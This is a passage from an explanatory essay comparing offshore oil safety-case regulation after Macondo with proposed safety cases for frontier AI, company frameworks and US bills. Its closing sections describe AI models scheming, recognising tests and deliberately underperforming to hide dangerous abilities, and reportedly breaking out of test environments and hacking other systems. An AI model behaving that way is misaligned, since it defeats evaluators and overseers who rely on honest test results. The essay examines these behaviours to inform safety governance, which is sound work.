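The 2013 revision also expanded the analysis of individual jobs and required accredited, independent auditors. A National Academies committee had preferred auditors employed by the operator because it thought a company would be more willing to act on findings it saw as its own.

Much of this list would also appear in the management system section of an Australian safety case, but SEMS lacks the rest of the case. An operator must analyse its hazards but does not have to argue that it has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable, and work can start without BSEE accepting the programme. In 2016 BSEE added a general duty to use engineering practices that reduce risk to "the lowest level practicable". By 2023 it had not indicated whether or how it would apply that duty to SEMS, according to the National Academies'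 *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023).

Another gap is that BSEE can enforce SEMS only against operators, even though contractors work at least 80% of the hours offshore and do most of the dangerous jobs. North Sea regulators can regulate contractors directly. The failures at Macondo were partly failures by BP and its contractors to pass on important information to each other.

US regulation looks closer to a safety case regime when all of BSEE's reviews are counted. BSEE approves drilling plans and permits, and since 1995 deepwater operators have also had to submit an operations plan that explains, from an assessment of risks and barriers, how they will produce oil safely. The National Academies regard this plan as close to a safety case. By 2013 the government had approved 1,271 such plans for 410 projects, with one death and no significant spills. But the plans cover production,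 and Macondo was an exploration well, so this record excludes the worst accident of the period.

The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council welcomed SEMS in 2012 as a first step towards a hybrid system, in which companies would manage risk towards stated goals but follow a few prescriptive requirements at the most dangerous moments. For example, an official would have to approve the cement and the barrier tests before a crew could leave a well. Under that rule, someone outside the companies would have reviewed the Macondo pressure test, whereas a safety case written months earlier might not have led to such a review. They also recommended that drilling contractors obtain an acknowledgement of compliance like Norway's.

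### The argument over safety cases

The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, argued in 2016 that SEMS was still too weak because it set no goal for risk reduction, so a company could complete every required activity without reducing its risk much. American rules also change slowly. BSEE often enforces outdated editions of industry standards, while Britain's HSE can revise what counts as good practice by administrative decision.

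The National Academies accepted much of this but doubted that the remedy would transfer easily. American law requires public notice and comment before a rule changes, so BSEE might be slower to act than HSE under any system. If BSEE added ALARP to SEMS and then issued citations for failing to meet it, companies might treat ALARP as just another formality.

Rena Steinzor, a law professor, attacked the Commission's recommendation of safety cases in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation*. She called them essentially self-regulation, because overworked officials would read a long theoretical plan and then leave the company to carry it out. Peter Wilkinson, who worked on Britain's offshore regime and helped design Australia's regulator, gave a different account in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He wrote that Britain adopted safety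 cases because the Piper Alpha inquiry concluded that prescriptive rules alone were not enough, and that companies found safety cases neither cheap nor easy. The Commission was not proposing to leave everything to the companies, since it had also asked for stricter rules alongside the safety case.

Steinzor's point about staff is harder to answer. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised the Commission, made the same point in a post to a system safety mailing list. Leveson (2014) counted about 100 Norwegian officials checking 105 installations, and about 60 American inspectors checking 3,500, or one inspector for every 58 installations. She also doubted that government salaries would attract enough people with the expertise to judge any argument a company might make.

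Many of those 3,500 installations were small platforms in shallow water, and the Commission proposed starting with deepwater rigs, so far fewer reviewers would have been needed. Congress has since paid for nearly twice as many inspectors in the Gulf. But a British safety case review can take 12 or more specialists several months, and in 2023 the National Academies still found BSEE short of expertise outside well design and production engineering. Wilkinson himself regards a strong regulator as essential, so on this point the two sides mostly disagree about whether the United States would pay for one.

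Steinzor also objected to the British risk figures, but she misstated how they are used. She wrote that a rig counts as safe if accidents kill no more than 1 in 1,000 workers, and that an operator need spend no more than £1 million to save a life. The first figure is the highest yearly risk HSE will tolerate, not a level it considers safe. The second is the value HSE places on saving a life, and operators must spend more than that unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under the American requirement to use the best available technology, the test is only whether benefits exceed costs. Steinzor could still reply that American agencies put a much higher value on a life, which would offset some or all of the difference.

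Her evidence about British rigs is more troubling. She cited an HSE inspection programme covering 100 facilities, which rated the condition of more than half as "poor". Ventilation systems meant to keep gas out of the areas where people shelter failed 64% of their tests. Accepted safety cases had not ensured that operators maintained their equipment. However, the figures do not show that American platforms were in better condition, and the safety case regulator itself found and published the faults.

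Steinzor wanted the government to require the best fail-safe technology and to prosecute managers after accidents. The blowout preventer was supposed to be fail-safe, but it failed at Macondo. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, both the industry and the government had trusted it too much despite repeated warnings.

Finally, she objected that British safety cases are secret, and that only the company, an official and sometimes a worker representative see the whole document. Nobody in this debate gave a good answer. Secrecy prevents other engineers from finding errors and makes it harder for researchers to study whether safety cases work, although a regulator can still challenge a case.

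Leveson's main objection was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone asked to argue that a rig is safe will collect reasons why it is, and a reviewer may read them with the same bias. The Nimrod safety case went wrong in much this way. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reported research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

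Wilkinson replied that Britain and Australia rely on rigorous challenge by the regulator for this reason. He added that prescriptive rules also rest on an unstated assumption, that anyone who follows them will be safe. Answering a similar point on the mailing list, Leveson wrote that a company that has to follow a set process cannot choose which evidence to present. That is an advantage where the process suits the system, but a company that faithfully follows an unsuitable process, as with the old American rules in deep water, can still miss the main danger.

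### Evidence on accidents

In her 2011 paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson pointed out that she gave no source and that North Sea data did not support this. Leveson also noted that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records under prescriptive rules. Wilkinson thought submarines were a poor comparison because one organisation runs a small number of similar vessels, while many companies run offshore facilities that are nearly all different.

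Wilkinson's own evidence was limited. He cited a 2003 review for HSE by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, but mixed views on whether they had improved safety culture. The review collected perceived benefits and did not compare accident rates. Wilkinson agreed with Leveson that rigorous studies were scarce.

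Major accidents are too rare to settle whether a safety regime works. Suppose a country has one every 20 years on average and a new regime halves that rate. The chance of no major accident in the next 20 years is about 37% at the old rate (e⁻¹) and 61% at the new one (e⁻⁰·⁵), so 20 years without one would be only weak evidence that the new regime had worked. When Steinzor wrote in 2011, Britain had had no comparable offshore disaster since Piper Alpha. When the auditors reported, Norway, which did not use safety cases, had had no major accident within the PSA's area of responsibility since 1985.

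Minor injuries happen often enough to be counted, but they are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, had good records on everyday safety before the Macondo blowout. Countries also differ in their equipment, wells and working culture. Leveson observed that Britain's good record on workplace safety began long before safety cases.

The National Academies' 2018 report *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* compared types of regulation more generally. It classed rules like SEMS as requirements to use certain means, in this case a management system, and criticised the habit of calling them "performance-based" when they do not require any particular result. Its *Summary Assessment* found that claims about the merits of each type were "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research was lacking. The report advised regulators to choose rules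 that suited the hazard, the companies and their own ability to enforce them, and often to combine several types.

By 2023, the third round of SEMS audits in the Gulf had shown progress, but some companies still treated the programme as a compliance exercise, and operators of old shallow-water facilities had twice as many deficiencies as those in deep water. The National Academies concluded that the reforms since Macondo had together reduced risk. However, their report found BSEE's incident data insufficient to determine a trend over the decade, so this conclusion rests on the committee's judgement and not on measured results.

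Researchers who work on safety cases have reached a similar view of their own field. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), of the University of York, wrote in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, as it is for most safety methods. They proposed studying how engineers use safety cases and testing competing explanations of how the cases affect safety. Andrew Rae, also at York, said in the mailing list discussion with Leveson that safety cases done properly ought to be better than prescription, but he was not convinced that any industry consistently did them properly, except possibly rail.

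## Which features do proposals for AI safety cases borrow?

AI researchers took up safety cases in 2024, largely because hazardous British industries already used them. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It describes four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

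*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) took its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence and applied it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It noted that other industries use safety cases for "go/no go" decisions, such as whether to build or license a system. Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government research body that became the AI Security Institute in 2025, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. *Safety cases at AISI* described the institute's plan to sketch cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, concentrating on loss of control and autonomy.

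In 2025 two international reviews, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, drew on both 2024 papers to define safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who study safety cases outside AI, published a detailed criticism, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They wrote that AI researchers had borrowed the term and the basic idea but departed from much of the established practice. All three work at the University of York, and Habli co-wrote the 2020 paper that found little evidence for the value of safety cases.

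### What the researchers took and what they left

The 2024 papers put the burden of proof on the developer, as a nuclear site licence puts it on the licensee. AI researchers also adopted the division of a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and some diagram their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which is common in military aviation.

The main difference is timing, since a nuclear safety case runs from early design to dismantling, while most proposed AI safety cases justify the release of a finished model. Feakins and colleagues use aircraft engines as a comparison. Engineers test an engine by firing birds at it, but their case for its safety also rests on design decisions made over years. An AI developer that tests only the finished model can report only that its tests found nothing wrong. A fuller case would also cover the choice of training data and methods, and monitoring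 after release.

This criticism applies more to the published examples than to the intended scope of safety cases. Clymer and colleagues focused on release decisions but wrote that their framework could be adapted to decisions about continuing training. The AI Security Institute defined a safety case as covering "a particular training or deployment context".

Clymer and colleagues also suggested that reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. After the Nimrod crash, Haddon-Cave wanted risk cases to replace safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea. That rejection does not show that using both documents would fail. A second document by someone looking for faults would address Leveson's worry about confirmation bias more directly than renaming the safety case would have.

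### Company frameworks and the law

The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their voluntary safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues at York. These frameworks set levels of dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The researchers compare these levels with safety integrity levels, which specify how much a safety function must reduce a risk. AI companies set their own levels, whereas carmakers take theirs from an international standard, ISO 26262. Under a voluntary framework, AI companies also don't need a regulator to accept the result.

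The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires something similar to a safety case, though not by that name. Developers that sign the code must submit a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. The code is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on the same developers. European officials receive the report but do not have to accept it before the developer releases the model.

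In the United States, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, but the federal government later turned against regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In June 2026, however, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By December the administration was in effect approving models before release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

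Three bills in Congress would put some of this into law:

- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Of the three, it most resembles the acceptance of a safety case, although a licensing authority can rely on test results without asking for a structured argument.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.
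- The FRONTIER Act would rely on developers' own safety frameworks and on licensed private verifiers, with no binding federal safety standards.

Representative Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Safety cases rest on the same reasoning, but the bills divide the burden of proof differently. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors have since revised. Under that version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. A provisional order would lapse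 after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, objected that the July bill let companies decide whether to release risky models even though they have a strong incentive to release them. An Australian offshore operator also analyses its own risks, but it can't start work until NOPSEMA accepts the analysis. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic has circulated might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

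| Feature | Source regime | AI research | Company frameworks and US bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | UK defence | Buhl and colleagues adapt the ministry's wording | Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted the term |
| Burden of proof on the developer | UK nuclear, Australian offshore | The developer justifies release | MONITOR requires approval; July FRONTIER makes the government justify a suspension |
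| Claims, arguments, evidence | UK nuclear | Templates and diagrams | July FRONTIER requires a framework and reports, with no set form of argument |
| Independent review | UK nuclear, Australian offshore | Reviewers could read a risk case too | Private verifiers in MONITOR and FRONTIER; government evaluators in SAFE |
| Approval before deployment | Australian offshore | Go/no-go decisions | MONITOR requires it; SAFE lets the government block a release |
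| Operating limits | UK nuclear | The case applies to a stated setting | SAFE allows limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Regular revision | UK nuclear, Australian offshore | Monitoring after release | July FRONTIER requires yearly audits and a new report after a substantial modification |
| Numerical risk levels and ALARP | UK nuclear | Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP | July FRONTIER sets harm thresholds and a benefit test |

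The operating limits in the SAFE AI Act would apply during development, the stage that the York researchers found missing from AI safety cases. This is unusual, since in nuclear power such limits apply to a running plant. The government could require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to keep to those limits. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

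In the July FRONTIER summary, employees have no part in writing or checking the framework, and developers do not have to notify the regulator of their main design choices before training. Australia's offshore rules include equivalent provisions for employee involvement and early notification. The bill goes further than British offshore practice on openness, because developers would have to publish their frameworks and redacted audits.

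### Who checks the argument

Under the July FRONTIER Act, only the largest developers would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that for the next tier down, an auditor would check only that the company followed its own framework. A company could therefore pass the audit by following a weak framework. Cullen's rail inquiry heard a similar complaint about audits of safety cases.

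The largest developers would also choose and hire their own verifiers. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the summary describes no power to stop a release. Congress's audit office would report every year on how independent the verifiers were, evidently because letting developers hire their own verifiers creates a conflict of interest.

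Government reviewers can come under pressure too. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI is meant to be independent, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In September ARI and other groups urged the Senate to require independent audits and have the government set the standards.

Reviewers also need enough time. OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would require a government evaluation before release. The evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed a deadline, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An understaffed agency would therefore make it easier for developers to release models. In Australia, by contrast, a slow review delays the operator.

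### Risk levels and ALARP

The July FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in certain ways, to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Clymer and colleagues set a higher threshold of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Both proposals specify how severe an event must be to count, but unlike Britain's nuclear levels, neither gives a tolerable frequency for such events.

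Under the bill, a model is adequately safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. ALARP is stricter. Suppose a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits and cause $1 billion in catastrophic harm, and a $10 million safeguard would halve the harm. The model would pass the bill's test without the safeguard, but ALARP would require the developer to add it, because it costs far less than the $500 million of harm it would prevent.

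Feakins and colleagues think ALARP could also help with risks to human survival. They note that in an ordinary risk calculation, even a negligible chance of extinction seems to carry infinite weight. The same difficulty arises in a calculation under ALARP, because if a measure's benefit is infinite, no cost can be grossly disproportionate to it. The developer would have to adopt every measure that reduced the risk at all, including never releasing the model.

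Nuclear inspectors avoid most such calculations by looking first at relevant good practice. The York researchers acknowledge that AI has few settled standards to serve as good practice. Yet they criticise Clymer and colleagues for proposing to turn arguments into hard standards, because they think safety cases should stay flexible. British nuclear regulation already combines standards with flexibility by using published standards but allowing departures from them.

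### A worked example

*Safety case template for frontier AI (2024)*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the AI Safety Institute, sets out an argument whose top claim is that a model has no capabilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk. To support this claim, the developer identifies ways the model could contribute to an attack and devises proxy tasks to represent them. It then defines the test conditions and reports the results.

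Suppose the developer worries that an unskilled criminal could use the model to break into a hospital's network. The developer builds a copy of such a network, gives the model ordinary hacking tools and lets it try 50 times. The model fails every time. The developer argues that the copy is at least as easy to break into as a real hospital's network, that the model had all the help the criminal could give it, and that it would therefore also fail in real use.

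The weakest step is inferring that a model that fails the tests is unable to do harm. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has about a 60% chance of failing all 50 tests (0.99⁵⁰). A criminal who ran it 300 times would have about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), if the attempts were independent. Better tools or further training could raise the odds. Feakins and colleagues find that one published cyber argument puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without the reasoning that would connect them. A reviewer would most need to challenge that reasoning.

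The developer should therefore say in advance what would reopen the case. Any success on a proxy task, substantial retraining, or a real attack in which the model carried out a step it had failed in testing would reopen it. A new hacking tool that made the model more capable would also reopen it, even if the developer had not changed the model. The five-year interval for Australian platforms would be far too long here.

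The top claim, that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, may already be false for some models. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) that developers were relying mainly on such inability arguments. By November 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs was describing models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. The developer of such a model would have to argue instead that its safeguards work, which requires different evidence.

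### How far the analogy holds

Engineers can use the records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will fail. A new AI model has no such record, and its predecessors may be a poor guide. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported that a training method had cut the rate of scheming in tests, where a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. To turn that rate into a yearly risk, an analyst would need to know how often similar situations arise in use and how much harm would follow. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not carry over to AI, but say that safety engineers already use qualitative arguments.

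A safety case also applies to a stated environment, but people use general-purpose models for almost anything. Buhl and colleagues answer that the stated environment can be widespread, open-ended use. This satisfies the definition, but the developer then has to support a much broader claim. A rig operator has to consider one crew and a known set of wells, whereas an AI developer has to consider millions of users, some of whom will look for ways around its safeguards.

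Unlike a pump under inspection, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and a scheming model might hide a dangerous ability. Balesni and colleagues use capability tests to estimate the chance of an unacceptable outcome if a model does scheme, but such a model has a reason to do badly on them. They also consider an argument that a model is incapable of scheming. If sound, this argument would make low scores on other tests more believable, but the developer would still need to support it with evidence the model could not have faked.

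Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases harm people's reasoning and thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence. The York researchers reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, so his criticism applies to the narrower version AI researchers have adopted. But the Nimrod team had four years to gather evidence about risks and still treated its safety case as paperwork.
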